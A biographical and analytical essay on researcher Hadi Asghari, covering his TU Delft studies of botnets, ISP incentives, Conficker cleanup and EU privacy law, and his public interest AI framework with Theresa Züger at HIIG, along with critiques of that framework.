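# Hadi Asghari: from internet security economics at TU Delft to public interest AI in Berlin

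## Posts held, from Tehran to Berlin

Hadi Asghari is a researcher in Berlin who works on how to protect public values, such as privacy and transparency, in digital systems. He began his academic career at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, where he measured how internet companies affect cybersecurity and privacy. By early 2021 he was working at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin on public interest AI, meaning AI whose purpose, development and oversight meet conditions drawn from theories of the public interest. He has co-written nearly all his papers, so his career is hard to separate from two research groups, Michel van Eeten's in Delft and Theresa Züger's in Berlin.

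### Tehran and Delft

Before he went into research, Asghari was a software engineer and entrepreneur in Tehran, according to HIIG's profile of him, *Hadi Asghari, Dr*, which gives no dates for those years and names no companies. He then did a doctorate at TU Delft. There he belonged to the Economics of Cybersecurity group, which van Eeten leads, according to *Hadi Asghari*, a short biography on the website of the journal Internet Policy Review. Neither source gives the year he started at Delft.

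The group works on security economics, the study of how the incentives of attackers, defenders and companies shape how secure systems are. In the handbook chapter *Economics of cybersecurity*, Asghari, van Eeten and Bauer doubt that anyone will ever find and fix every security flaw, because the problem is too complex. If some flaws will always remain, it matters who has a reason to fix which ones, and who bears the losses when nobody does.

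A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. The attacker might use it to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it goes down. The owner of an infected machine often loses very little and may never notice, so he has little reason to clean it. The people who get the spam are harmed, but they have no access to the machine. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who could prevent it.

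That is why the field pays so much attention to intermediaries, the organisations that provide the internet's infrastructure or platforms. One example is an internet service provider (ISP), which connects homes and businesses to the internet. An ISP can work out which customer is behind an infected connection and warn that customer or cut the connection off. But contacting customers costs money, and much of the benefit goes to people on other networks. If the data exist, a researcher can find out whether ISPs act anyway and why some do more than others.

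Van Eeten's team has made a speciality of getting such data. It analyses large-scale internet measurements and records of security incidents to find out how the markets for internet services deal with security risks, as TU Delft's *Michel van Eeten* puts it. His clients have included the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms) and the OECD, for which he studied the economics of malware and the part ISPs play in fighting botnets, according to Internet Policy Review's *Michel van Eeten*. Some of the work had practical results. In TU Delft's *Governance of Cyber Security*, the university reports that the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and the ISPs set up a central clearinghouse for botnet data on the basis of the team's evaluation. TU Delft names Asghari among nine researchers involved in this line of work, without specifying who did which part. (It also reports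 that the clearinghouse is widely seen as a success, but that is a university describing its own project.)

Asghari made at least two research visits to the United States in these years. Internet Policy Review lists him at George Washington University in 2014 and as a visiting research scholar at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in 2015 and 2016. HIIG's shorter account mentions only Princeton, and only 2016, but may leave out the earlier year. Neither source gives months, so it is unclear whether he made one visit to Princeton that ran into the new year or two separate visits.

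He defended his thesis on 29 February 2016. The day and month come from *Bit by bit security*, a poem about the dissertation by Bauke Steenhuisen in TU Delft's newspaper. The poem doesn't give the year, but 29 February occurs only in leap years, and 2016 is the one that fits the rest of Asghari's career. The George Washington visit therefore came before he had his doctorate, as did any time at Princeton in 2015.

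Steenhuisen gives the main title of the thesis as *Cybersecurity via Intermediaries*, and the subtitle describes a plan much like the one above, which is to analyse security measurements, use them to understand intermediaries' incentives, and inform public policy. HIIG gives the topic as "Analyzing Security Metrics for Public Policy". In the same year Asghari and colleagues published their handbook chapter, which TU Delft files under its Organisation and Governance section.

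Asghari's next recorded post was assistant professor at TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. His biography in Internet Policy Review gives the title but not the dates. It must be from 2016 or later, because it describes the Princeton visits as past, and he was still in van Eeten's group when it was written. His subject had shifted somewhat, to the governance and economics of privacy, where he used empirical methods to answer policy questions. He had also co-written papers and reports for the OECD, the Dutch government and the European Commission. TU Delft lists privacy first among his topics, followed by empirical studies and "security reputation metrics", which are roughly scores for how well companies keep their networks clean. Web searches turned up no public record of when he left Delft.

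### The move to HIIG

HIIG's work on AI is closer to the social sciences than to engineering, although its teams include computer scientists. HIIG's *Societal Values, Transformation and Artificial Intelligence* describes Asghari's current research area as a mix of political theory, media and technology studies, computer science and social science. Researchers there ask how digital technology could serve sustainability, the public interest and democratic values, and they work with civil society groups during the research rather than just giving them the results. HIIG also puts a lot of effort into getting research to people who might use it. Its AI & Society Lab, which Züger heads, exists partly for that purpose, and HIIG's *Theresa Züger, Dr* describes the lab's aim as an AI strategy for Europe that is inclusive, sustainable and respectful of human rights. Other projects at the institute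 have dealt with human oversight of automated lending decisions, women in the tech sector, and a German government report on how young people volunteer in a digital age.

Asghari first appears in HIIG's records on 24 February 2021, when he took part in an online session at KI-Camp, an event of the German Informatics Society. He, Züger, Freya Hewett, Judith Faßbender and Jakob Stolberg-Larsen spoke about what AI in the public interest means and how to build it. So he had joined HIIG by then, but the institute gives no starting date.

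He kept working on privacy after moving to Berlin. In May 2021 he presented a paper, written with Thomas van Biemen and Martijn Warnier, on delegated access requests, in which one party asks companies for personal data on behalf of the people concerned. He belongs to a network at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel for research on such requests. In April 2023 he sat on the jury there for René Mahieu's doctoral thesis on the right of access to personal data in the EU.

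### The Public Interest AI group

The people in that February session were early members of the Public Interest AI research group, which ran from October 2020 to September 2024 and was funded by Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research, according to HIIG's *Public Interest AI*. Political strategies, international guidelines and funding programmes all name the common good as a central goal for AI, but HIIG points out that nobody has made clear how to pursue it in a real project, or how to check afterwards whether a project has done so. To fill this gap, the group wanted a concept that had a sound theoretical basis and that developers could use. Its members also compiled a dataset of projects around the world that describe their AI as serving the public interest, to see what already existed.

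Much of the group's practical work happened in three doctoral projects:

- One was about simplifying German texts automatically, for people with learning difficulties, say, or people learning German. It led to Simba, a web app that simplifies a user's own text, with a browser extension that summarises web pages.
- Another was about fact-checking. It aimed at a tool that searches for claims that may contain disinformation, so that fact-checkers have less to trawl through themselves.
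- The remaining project was about participation: how the people affected by a data project can have a say in who gets access to the data and what happens to them. The plan was a catalogue of reusable solutions, an idea that comes originally from architecture.

HIIG doesn't say who worked on which of the three projects, but the members' publications make it fairly obvious. Hewett published on text simplification, Sami Nenno on detecting claims and on the content of fact-checks, and Faßbender on participatory approaches to data projects. Stolberg-Larsen was also a researcher in the group, and wrote a 2022 paper with Asghari and Züger on using incomplete data collected by volunteers to estimate how accessible a region is. By April 2025, a later version of HIIG's *Public Interest AI* listed him as former staff. The lists of former and current staff also include several student assistants and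 Daniel Pothmann, who handled knowledge transfer.

Asghari was the group's postdoc, according to an older version of HIIG's *Hadi Asghari, Dr*, where the list of talks stops in November 2023. So he already had a doctorate and a record of empirical research when the others were working on their dissertations, and he may well have run the group jointly with Züger.

Züger led the group, and every source that names a leader names only her. HIIG's *Bio Theresa Züger* (2025) and Silbersalz Festival's speaker biography, *Dr. Theresa Züger*, both identify her as its leader. The festival biography describes it as a junior research group, a German funding format that normally gives one early-career researcher a team of their own. HIIG's entry for Züger and Asghari's *Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest* (2024) lists her as "Research Group Lead" and him as "Associated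 Researcher".

HIIG does use the title of co-lead, so its absence for Asghari is more significant. In that same entry, Züger is co-lead of a different project, on human oversight of automated decisions, and Daniela Dicks was once co-lead of the AI & Society Lab. HIIG does not call Asghari a co-lead in any version of his profile, from the older one to September 2026, and a web search found no one else who does. Sources differ only on whether he is a postdoc or an associated researcher, which looks like a change over time rather than a disagreement.

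Asghari had a substantial role in the project. HIIG writes in its profile of Züger that she developed the theoretical understanding of public interest AI together with him, and he is the only colleague it names in its account of her research. The two also moderated a workshop on AI systems for the public interest at the German Conference on AI in Berlin in September 2023, and three weeks later held another, with Hewett and Faßbender, at an internet researchers' conference in Philadelphia. In 2024 they edited a special issue of Internet Policy Review. A second workshop at the German AI conference followed in Würzburg that September. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Public Interest AI* (Asghari and Züger, 2025) contains its six peer-reviewed papers, on subjects from public health modelling to the generation of satellite images.

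Asghari also gave his own talks and classes. For example, he taught sessions at the universities of Göttingen and Erfurt in 2023 and spoke to the German branch of the UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for responsible business, about AI and human rights risks. At a think tank conference in 2022, he presented a poster on whether the bodies that write technical standards for AI are inclusive enough.

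### Since the group ended

His title at HIIG changed around when the funding ran out. In the older profile, he was a *Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, the usual German term for a staff researcher. By November 2024, in a newer version of HIIG's *Hadi Asghari, Dr*, he was an associated researcher in the AI & Society Lab, a title German institutes often give to people who stay connected without a regular staff post. Hewett, Faßbender and Nenno had the same title by April 2025. Züger stayed on and started Impact AI, a project to develop a way of auditing what AI projects do for the public interest and sustainability.

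As of September 2026, Asghari is still an associated researcher at HIIG, now in the research area on societal values, transformation and AI, where Züger is head of research. HIIG lists Public Interest AI as a completed project.

He also has, or has had, a connection to the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). In Asghari and Nenno (2025), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, he lists TU Berlin as his first affiliation and HIIG as his second, with a TU Berlin email address, while Nenno lists only HIIG. The paper examines how large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language) represent political ways of framing an issue. They presented the work at a workshop in Vilnius on 9 September 2024, but the paper is dated 2025, so the affiliation could belong to either year.

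His past or current role at TU Berlin is unknown. HIIG doesn't mention the university in its profile of him, and several web searches found no TU Berlin page with a job title or dates. On GitHub, Asghari describes himself as a research scientist in Berlin who focuses on responsible AI, web measurements, language processing, and security and privacy, but he names no employer.

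## Delft research on botnets, internet providers and privacy law

In his thesis, *Cybersecurity via Intermediaries* (2016), Asghari tried to work out intermediaries' incentives from incident data and network logs. The thesis contains a literature review, four empirical studies and two chapters of reflection. Two studies are about botnets, one is about weaknesses among certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's identity, and one is about why ISPs install deep packet inspection, which lets them look inside their customers' traffic. All four compare countries over several years.

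The method depends on comparison because server logs don't show incentives directly. In *Security Economics*, Moore (2024) gives an old example from banking. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card payment, while British banks could often blame the customer for being careless with a PIN. The technology was much the same in both countries, but Britain had more fraud per head because its banks had less reason to prevent it. The Delft studies apply this logic to ISPs and infected computers.

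An ISP has incentives both for and against cleaning up infected computers. The work costs it money and mostly helps other people. It also wins the ISP few customers, because people choose mainly on price and can't tell which ISP is more careful. But an ISP whose network sends too much spam may be blacklisted. Other networks then refuse its mail, and its customers call the help desk.

There was some reason to think that costs were discouraging ISPs from acting on infections. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), which Asghari co-wrote with van Eeten, Bauer and others, reports that one large ISP with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. If 5% of its customers' machines were infected, a typical estimate at the time, about 200,000 machines were infected. Even at 1%, the number would have been 40,000.

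This doesn't prove that the ISP, which hadn't caused the infections, did too little. Prevention is costly, as Asghari and colleagues point out in their handbook chapter, and an ISP underinvests only if further cleaning would save everyone else more than it costs. Nobody had the data to work that out, or even to tell which ISPs were doing better.

### Tracing spam to a provider

No count existed of the infected machines in each ISP's network, so Van Eeten's team used spam as a stand-in. Botnets sent some 80 to 90% of all spam between 2005 and 2008, so an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) that sent spam probably had an infected machine behind it. The team used a spam trap, an internet domain that nobody uses for real mail, so practically everything it receives is spam. Over those years the trap logged 63 billion messages and connection attempts from about 138 million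 IP addresses.

The team then linked each address to an ISP. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. For every address, the team looked up the network and country it belonged to when the message arrived, using historical records because addresses move between networks. No database matched networks to ISPs, so the team did this by hand, comparing registration records with market data on 200 ISPs in 40 countries. Where one ISP had bought another, they assigned the network to the current owner.

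Infections were highly concentrated. In 2008, ten ISPs accounted for around 30% of the world's spam-sending addresses, and 50 accounted for over half. The other 150 ISPs in the set added only eight percentage points. This concentration is useful for policy because there were between 4,000 and 100,000 ISPs in the world, depending on the definition, too many for any government to deal with. The top 50 were mostly large, established companies that a ministry could meet with.

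Among ISPs of similar size, the number of infected machines typically varied by a factor of 100, and within a single country it could vary by a factor of more than ten. The ranking was fairly stable, with 28 ISPs among the 50 worst per subscriber in all four years.

Some of this could be measurement error. Several machines in a home or office often share one address, so the trap counts them as one. Many ISPs also change their customers' addresses from time to time, so the trap can count one machine several times. The team repeated their analyses with spam volume and with daily averages, which are less affected by changing addresses, and the main patterns held.

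A remaining problem is that some ISPs block port 25, the channel through which computers send mail directly. This hides infected machines from the spam trap without cleaning them. The bots often switched to the ISP's own mail servers, and spam recovered within about a month, but where it didn't, the ISP looks better than it should. Van Eeten and colleagues were not very concerned about this because they considered blocking good practice anyway.

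They were less successful at explaining the differences. Large ISPs had slightly fewer infections per customer than small ones, contrary to a claim by Tyler Moore and two colleagues that the largest are "too big to block" and so face little pressure. Revenue per customer made no difference. Countries with more pirated software tended to have more infections, though one of the regressions showed the opposite.

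The evidence on government action is weaker still. The team used membership of the London Action Plan, an international agreement to cooperate against spam, as a rough sign of a government's commitment. Members had fewer infections in the simple comparison and in the regression on total numbers. In the more elaborate regression on infections per subscriber, the effect of membership depends on a country's education and piracy levels, and at the sample averages it is close to zero. The paper calls this "limited evidence". *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010), the Internet Governance Project's summary of the version for the OECD, makes the slightly stronger claim that government efforts "seem to help".

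The paper's main causal inference is that ISPs have room to choose how they deal with infections. If the law and the market dictated what they did, similar ISPs in the same country should have similar infection rates, and they don't. I think the inference is plausible, but the team measured infections rather than the ISPs' efforts to reduce them.

One ISP's customers may have older computers or worse security habits than those of another ISP in the same country. The study also has no data on how many customers each ISP contacted or cut off.

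### Conficker and the national clean-up programmes

Spam data reflect the actions of both attackers and defenders, so a fall in infections may mean that ISPs cleaned up or that attackers moved on. The next study, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), examined a botnet without this problem.

Conficker was a worm that began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web domains, which it generated by a formula, and the attackers needed to register only one of them to send it instructions. After security researchers worked out the formula, an industry coalition took over or blocked the domains in advance. It pointed many of them at its own servers, known as sinkholes, which logged every machine that connected. The attackers lost control of most of the botnet in 2009. After that, the number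 of infected machines depended mainly on how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers, and six years later nearly a million still had the worm.

The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014, and the team used them for 62 countries. Changing addresses were again the main source of error. A Dutch subscriber might keep the same address for months, while a German one typically got a new address every 24 hours, so a weekly count would make Germany look far worse than it was. The team therefore counted the addresses that appeared in an average hour, because few machines change address in that time. This method misses every computer that is switched off, but the rate of decline is still correct if the share missed is the same each year. The method is less reliable for comparing the size of the botnet between countries. The team also removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures, and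 left out India and Malaysia because their counts were too unreliable.

In every country the botnet grew quickly, levelled off and then slowly shrank. The team described this with a curve in two parts:

- Before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- After the peak: bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))

In the first part, r is the growth rate, K the ceiling that the botnet approaches as it runs out of vulnerable machines, and t₀ the midpoint of the growth. In the second, H is the height of the peak, t_P its date, and γ the share of the remaining bots that disappears each week. The team had tried standard epidemic models, but their assumptions don't hold over six years, and different parameter values sometimes fitted equally well. The simpler curve fitted every country closely.

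The median γ was 0.009, which means that the botnet shrank by 37% a year. At that rate, it halves in about a year and a half. The decline was 23% a year in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest.

By then several countries, including Germany, Australia, Ireland, Japan and South Korea, had set up national programmes in which ISPs warned customers and helped them clean their machines. The team compared cleanup rates in countries with and without a programme and found no clear evidence that infections fell faster where one existed. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up by chance more than half the time even if the programmes made no difference.

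The Register (2015) overstated this result when it reported that the researchers had called the programmes "largely failures". Only a handful of countries had such a programme, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Staff at the German centre told the team that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. ISPs may also have ignored Conficker because its owners had abandoned it, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how they treat a live threat.

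Asghari and colleagues answered that last point by arguing that a programme has still failed at something if it can't get ISPs to act on reliable data. The machines weren't harmless either, since about 284,000 addresses also appeared in the logs of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. These were 15% of that botnet's addresses, or 6% when compared day by day to reduce errors. Asghari told CIO, in *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, that even a small percentage of the internet "turns into millions of computers".

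Piracy and a country's level of digital development together accounted for 78% of the variation in how high Conficker infection rates peaked, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things equal, the peak was about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed Windows turn off automatic updates for fear of losing their copy. The team concluded that such factors had mattered more than the national programmes for both spread and cleanup. But the 78% applies to the peak, and the most important test of the programmes is the decline. The team found only a weak correlation between the decline and how fast people replaced old versions of Windows.

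The group was also involved in policy in the Netherlands. The Dutch clearinghouse for botnet data is very probably AbuseHub, which the Conficker paper lists as the national programme. AbuseHub had been running for two years when TU Delft called it a success, and the ministry that helped set it up also funds the group's research.

The Conficker data contain one hint that the Dutch clearinghouse helped. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of Dutch bots that were in ISPs' networks, rather than those of companies or universities, fell from 72% to 37%. In the other countries with programmes, the share changed by at most seven percentage points. However, the two largest Dutch ISPs already had their own programmes in 2011, before the national one replaced them, so it is hard to say what the clearinghouse added.

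### The same method applied to privacy law

Privacy law raises a similar question about companies that operate in many countries. If a Belgian visits the Dutch news site nu.nl, which has a Finnish owner and servers in Ireland, which country's cookie rules does the site follow? In *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, Van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2019) expected websites to keep things simple by following the rules of their main audience's country, whoever was visiting.

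In January 2019, seven months after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, they visited websites from 15 EU countries, Canada, Switzerland and the United States, using an automated browser routed through servers in each country. They chose the top 100 sites for each country's domain, such as .fr or .nl, and used .com for the United States. After failed visits, 1,543 sites remained. To detect a cookie notice, their software searched each page for over 9,000 element names from a browser extension that hides such notices.

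It found notices on 40% of sites. The rate varied widely by country domain, with notices on 67% of .fr sites but only 21% of .pt sites and 18% of .ca sites. The visitor's location made almost no difference, and adding the visitor's country to a statistical model that already included the domain made the model slightly worse. The exception was .com, where visiting from inside the EU roughly doubled the odds of seeing a notice, partly because sites like google.com redirect people to a local version.

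In a manual check of Canadian, Spanish and Dutch sites, the software almost never reported a notice that wasn't there, but it missed about 18% of real ones, mostly Dutch "cookie walls" that block the whole page. So 40% is probably too low, and the comparison between countries somewhat understates how many Dutch sites show notices. The result on location should be less affected, since the software would usually miss the same wall wherever the site was visited from.

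The study's design is better suited to showing the effect of a visitor's location than the effect of a site's domain. Van Eijk and colleagues visited each site from 18 places within three days, so little changed between visits except the visitor's apparent location. But French sites differ from Portuguese ones in much more than the law, and the researchers call their own explanations based on national regulators speculative. Domain also leaves most of the variation between sites unexplained. The finding may not extend to everything a site does with cookies. In *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)*, Stenwreth, Täng and Morel later tested 804 websites and found that location does affect whether visitors see a cookie paywall, which asks them to accept tracking or pay.

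In *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) tested what companies actually do by using people's legal right to ask a company for the data it holds on them. The "Brussels effect" is the idea that EU rules spread through markets, because once a company has changed its systems for Europe, it may be cheaper to use them everywhere. Canada was a good place to test this because Canadians already had a similar right of access, and their federal law on it didn't change when the GDPR took effect. In Europe, however, companies now faced fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever was higher.

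In April and May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, 17 participants in Canada and the EU sent 80 requests to airlines and social media companies. The team analysed 76 of them and compared the answers with two studies from 2013. They scored each answer as helpful or not, considering things like speed and detail.

| Requests with a helpful answer | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, social media | 1 of 11 | 5 of 21 |
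| Canada, airlines | no data | 9 of 23 |
| EU, social media | 5 of 28 | 5 of 17 |
| EU, airlines | 4 of 9 | 8 of 15 |

These numbers are small, and the change from one of 11 to five of 21 could easily be luck. The team used a Bayesian regression to account for the sector, the company, where it was based and how persistent the requester was. They put the probability of a real improvement at 91% for requests under EU law and 82% for those outside it. The second figure, which they call the likelihood that the Brussels effect exists, is strictly the likelihood that answers got better between 2013 and 2018. Companies might have improved over those five years without the GDPR, for instance by building tools that let users download their own data. The study had no group of people whom the GDPR could not have affected, so the regression can't separate the law's effect from other improvements.

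To address this objection, Mahieu and colleagues looked for evidence on timing in old copies of the companies' privacy policies. Almost all the policies had changed in April or May 2018, usually for Canadians as well. Before the GDPR, 9 of 33 policies mentioned the right to complain to a regulator, and afterwards 34 of 35 did. This is much better evidence of a Brussels effect, though only on what companies write. As for behaviour, 20 companies received requests from both sides of the Atlantic, and 12 gave the same or nearly the same answer to both. In the other eight cases, Europeans and Canadians each got the better answer four times. These results fit a single worldwide procedure, but they can't show when or why the companies adopted it.

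The team also argue that fear of fines drove the change, since the right of access was hardly new. That is reasonable, but they inferred it from the theory and didn't test it. The .com result from the cookie study is a useful counterpoint, since it suggests that some sites treat Europeans differently when it is easy to do so.

After moving to Berlin, Asghari returned to the link between privacy law and security. The GDPR requires an organisation that suffers a data breach to notify the data protection authority, and also the people affected if the breach threatens their rights and freedoms. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) identifies six goals for this duty and assesses its strengths and weaknesses against them. The paper is a legal and economic analysis rather than another measurement study, but it deals with a problem familiar from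 the botnet work. As Moore explains, a company that loses its customers' data doesn't bear the full cost, and it often keeps quiet about the loss if the law allows it.

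## The theory of public interest AI written with Theresa Züger

At Delft, Asghari assumed that fewer infected computers and stronger privacy benefit the public, and studied who had an incentive to bring them about. In Berlin, he and Theresa Züger, who led the Public Interest AI group, asked the more basic question of how to tell whether a technology is in the public interest. They set out their answer in *AI for the public* (2022), published in the journal AI & Society.

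Züger and Asghari think people are too quick to conclude that a project is "AI for good", often without knowing who took part in the design or what the system achieved. The usual remedy is ethical guidelines, most of which share values such as fairness and transparency. Züger and Asghari mostly agree with these values, but they object that the guidelines leave it to engineers to put them into practice, give outsiders little means of checking, and seldom address whether to use AI in the first place. A system that affects the public also raises questions of power and democratic legitimacy, which developers' good intentions can't settle. They therefore shift attention from values to the process by which a society decides about a system.

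They draw on political theory and law for that process. The philosopher Virginia Held argued that an interest is more than a want, because whoever asserts it must justify it. Someone must then weigh rival justifications case by case, which requires a political system for doing so. Barry Bozeman, who writes on public policy, defines the public interest as the outcomes that best serve the long-run survival and well-being of a group of people regarded as a public. He adds that these outcomes can change even within a single case. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought citizens could work out their shared interests by debating with open minds, somewhat as scientists do. He knew that the public could be misled, but expected an open democracy to correct itself.

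All this is mostly about procedure. The legal scholar Mike Feintuck, who studied how British and American courts and policymakers have used the concept of the public interest, adds some substance by concluding that its core is equality of citizenship. AI systems also affect people who aren't citizens, so Züger and Asghari extend this to the equality of all human beings, as in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

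Züger and Asghari answer the objection that "public interest" is as vague as "good" by saying that justice and democracy are hard to define too, and that some ambiguity lets each generation redefine the ideal for itself. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it means the definition can't do much to separate good projects from bad ones, so the conditions they attach to it have to.

### The five conditions

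In Züger and Asghari's theory, anyone who wants to use AI must publicly justify it to the people concerned. The justification must explain how the system would help with a problem and why it is better than the alternatives, and rest on something the public already shares, such as a constitution, a law or an agreed goal. A project run mainly for profit does not qualify as public interest AI, even if it harms nobody and follows every ethics guideline, but non-profit companies can qualify. Züger and Asghari acknowledge that some economists count profitability itself as a contribution to the public interest, but point to market failures such as pollution and monopoly pricing.

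The system must also serve equality and human rights, or at least not undermine them. This requires more than removing bias from data. Züger and Asghari give the example of Facebook's newsfeed, which would be technically unbiased if it showed misinformation to every group in equal amounts, but would do nothing for equality between users, advertisers and the platform. Another of their examples is computer vision that diagnoses autism. Even an accurate system might give patients less say by adding technical authority to the authority doctors already have. They also include future generations, so a model's energy use counts against it.

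Deliberation, or co-design, is necessary because no team of developers can determine the public interest alone, however skilled or diverse it is. The public includes the system's users, the people whose data trained it, and everyone its decisions affect. For a system that predicts city traffic, that means residents as well as planners. Town hall meetings, surveys and interviews can all work. A project fails if it consults people for show and ignores their recommendations, a practice critics call "participation washing".

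Technical safeguards cover data quality and system accuracy, privacy, and safety and security. Züger and Asghari tie accuracy to the justification, since a system that doesn't work has lost its reason to exist. For security, they suggest monitoring failures and harms and focusing effort where they occur, an approach similar to Asghari's earlier work on botnets.

Finally, a system should be open to validation. Outsiders must be able to inspect how it was designed and compare its results with the original justification. Open source code and open data are the ideal, and a team that can't publish them should explain why and offer another way to check the system. There should also be a direct way to contact the people responsible, who must have the power to change the system or shut it down.

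### SyRI and Project Connect

Züger and Asghari apply the conditions to two systems. SyRI ("System Risk Indicator") combined many sources of government data to detect benefit and tax fraud. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs used it from 2014 to 2019, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Several NGOs sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered an immediate stop because SyRI violated the right to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

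UNICEF's Project Connect maps schools and their internet connections. Its software searches satellite images for buildings shaped like schools, in countries where official records are often wrong or missing. By the time of the paper, it had added the locations of 23,100 schools in eight countries, including Kenya, Honduras and Kazakhstan, and was continuing as part of UNICEF's Giga initiative.

| Condition | SyRI | Project Connect |
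|---|---|---|
| Public justification | Legitimate aim, but it didn't succeed in detecting fraud | Cheaper than other ways of mapping such large areas |
| Equality | Targeted poor neighbourhoods | Data that can help widen access to the internet and education |
| Deliberation or co-design | Brief debate in parliament, no role for citizens or civil society | Many partner organisations, but unclear how affected citizens can take part |
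| Technical safeguards | Few details disclosed; serious privacy concerns at the data protection authority | Rules on children's data; expert mappers check the results |
| Openness to validation | Secret, supposedly to stop fraudsters gaming it | Open dataset, open-source tool and peer-reviewed paper |

SyRI shows that a good purpose isn't enough to justify a system. According to Züger and Asghari, neither the judges nor the NGOs disputed that detecting fraud is in the public interest, and both houses of parliament had approved the system. The justification failed because SyRI invaded people's privacy without delivering the benefit, and nobody could have been sure of this outcome before the system ran.

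Two cases are a limited test of the framework, though. Züger and Asghari already knew that SyRI had failed in court and that Project Connect looked like a success. They assessed Project Connect from its own documentation and exchanges with its team. The project is justified as a way to improve education and reduce poverty, so the 23,100 schools it mapped don't show whether it achieved its aim. Züger and Asghari don't say whether a project can pass if, like this one, it only partly meets the condition on deliberation. They suggest that SyRI would have avoided its fate if the ministry had followed their approach, but they call this a hypothesis for further research.

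### Who decides?

Züger and Asghari don't say who decides whether a justification is good enough. A project's initiators make the case, citizens discuss it, and outsiders check it. A parliament or a court can rule on a government system, but there may be no such body for a university's or a charity's project, and the team could decide for itself that it has consulted enough people. Züger and Asghari list how much deliberation a project needs, and what kind, as an open question.

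In theory, the equality condition stops a harmful system from getting through a sound procedure. If a well-run citizens' assembly approved a system that discriminated, the system would still fail that condition. But people disagree about what equality requires too, and those who are harmed may be few or may not take part in the procedure.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), legal scholars in Brisbane, take up this problem in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, which builds on Züger and Asghari's account. They study commercial AI companies, most of which Züger and Asghari would exclude for being profit-driven. Still, many of the faults Cohen and Suzor find in corporate deliberation could also occur in a non-profit project.

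One weakness is that the participants may not represent everyone affected. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude, but such a model affects a far more varied group of people, which grows as new uses appear. Another weakness is that the organiser sets the agenda. Interviews with AI developers suggest that companies tend to ask the public narrow questions instead of involving it early, when they decide what problem to solve. People may also appear to agree only because others were left out or stayed silent.

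Cohen and Suzor therefore want people outside a company to be able to challenge its decisions, collectively and after the fact. They set out three requirements for this:

- People need ways to organise. Most existing appeal procedures deal with individual complaints, and many people lack the time or money to bring one.
- Power has to be divided among several bodies that check one another. Formal authority may not be enough: OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back.
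- Critics need information that the company doesn't control, for example from independent audits, public reports of incidents or something like freedom-of-information requests.

SyRI supports their case fairly well. Organised NGOs and an independent court stopped it, even though the ministry withheld technical details. Cohen and Suzor's own example is robodebt, an unlawful Australian government scheme. It took complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, class actions and several official inquiries to expose what was wrong with it. But both examples also show that challenges often come after people have been harmed. Deliberation at the start could prevent some of that harm, so it makes sense to want both deliberation and challenges.

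Züger and Asghari's framework already has some room for this. A direct line to someone who can shut a system down is a way of contesting it. In their introduction to the 2024 special issue of Internet Policy Review, Züger and Asghari write that AI development "needs to allow contestation". But a direct line doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they hear. Cohen and Suzor's proposals go further here, because they give outsiders some leverage.

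### Is "public interest AI" just more AI?

Birhane of the AI Accountability Lab makes a harsher criticism in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, written after the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, which had public interest AI as one of its themes. Birhane argues that the term usually covers three kinds of effort: giving public institutions the resources to build their own AI, often by copying the industry; using AI to solve social problems; and making existing systems less biased. In Birhane's view, all three give the public more AI while a few companies keep their power. Better health data, for instance, might mainly benefit the companies that hold them.

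Birhane doesn't mention Züger and Asghari, and part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. Züger and Asghari ask for a reason to use AI at all, and they reject the idea that less bias is enough. Their fifth condition also resembles the independent audits and public records that Birhane recommends. The criticism about scale does apply to them, because their five conditions apply to one project at a time, and a project could meet all of them while renting its computing power from a dominant company.

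Birhane calls AI technologies inherently exploitative, no matter who runs them. If that were strictly true, no AI system could meet the equality condition. But Birhane also recommends Māori language technologies as an example of communities developing technology for themselves, so the position seems to leave room for some projects.

The special issue contains similar objections. In one opinion piece, Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argue that regulators should look at how a few companies produce AI-based services. In another, Rainer Rehak argues that sustainable AI can't exist under present conditions. As editors, Züger and Asghari call both views legitimate and describe themselves as "somewhat more optimistic" about good uses of AI, but they don't rebut either view in detail. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the two professors also warn that "public interest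 AI" could turn into a marketing label.

### The explanation primer and the special issue

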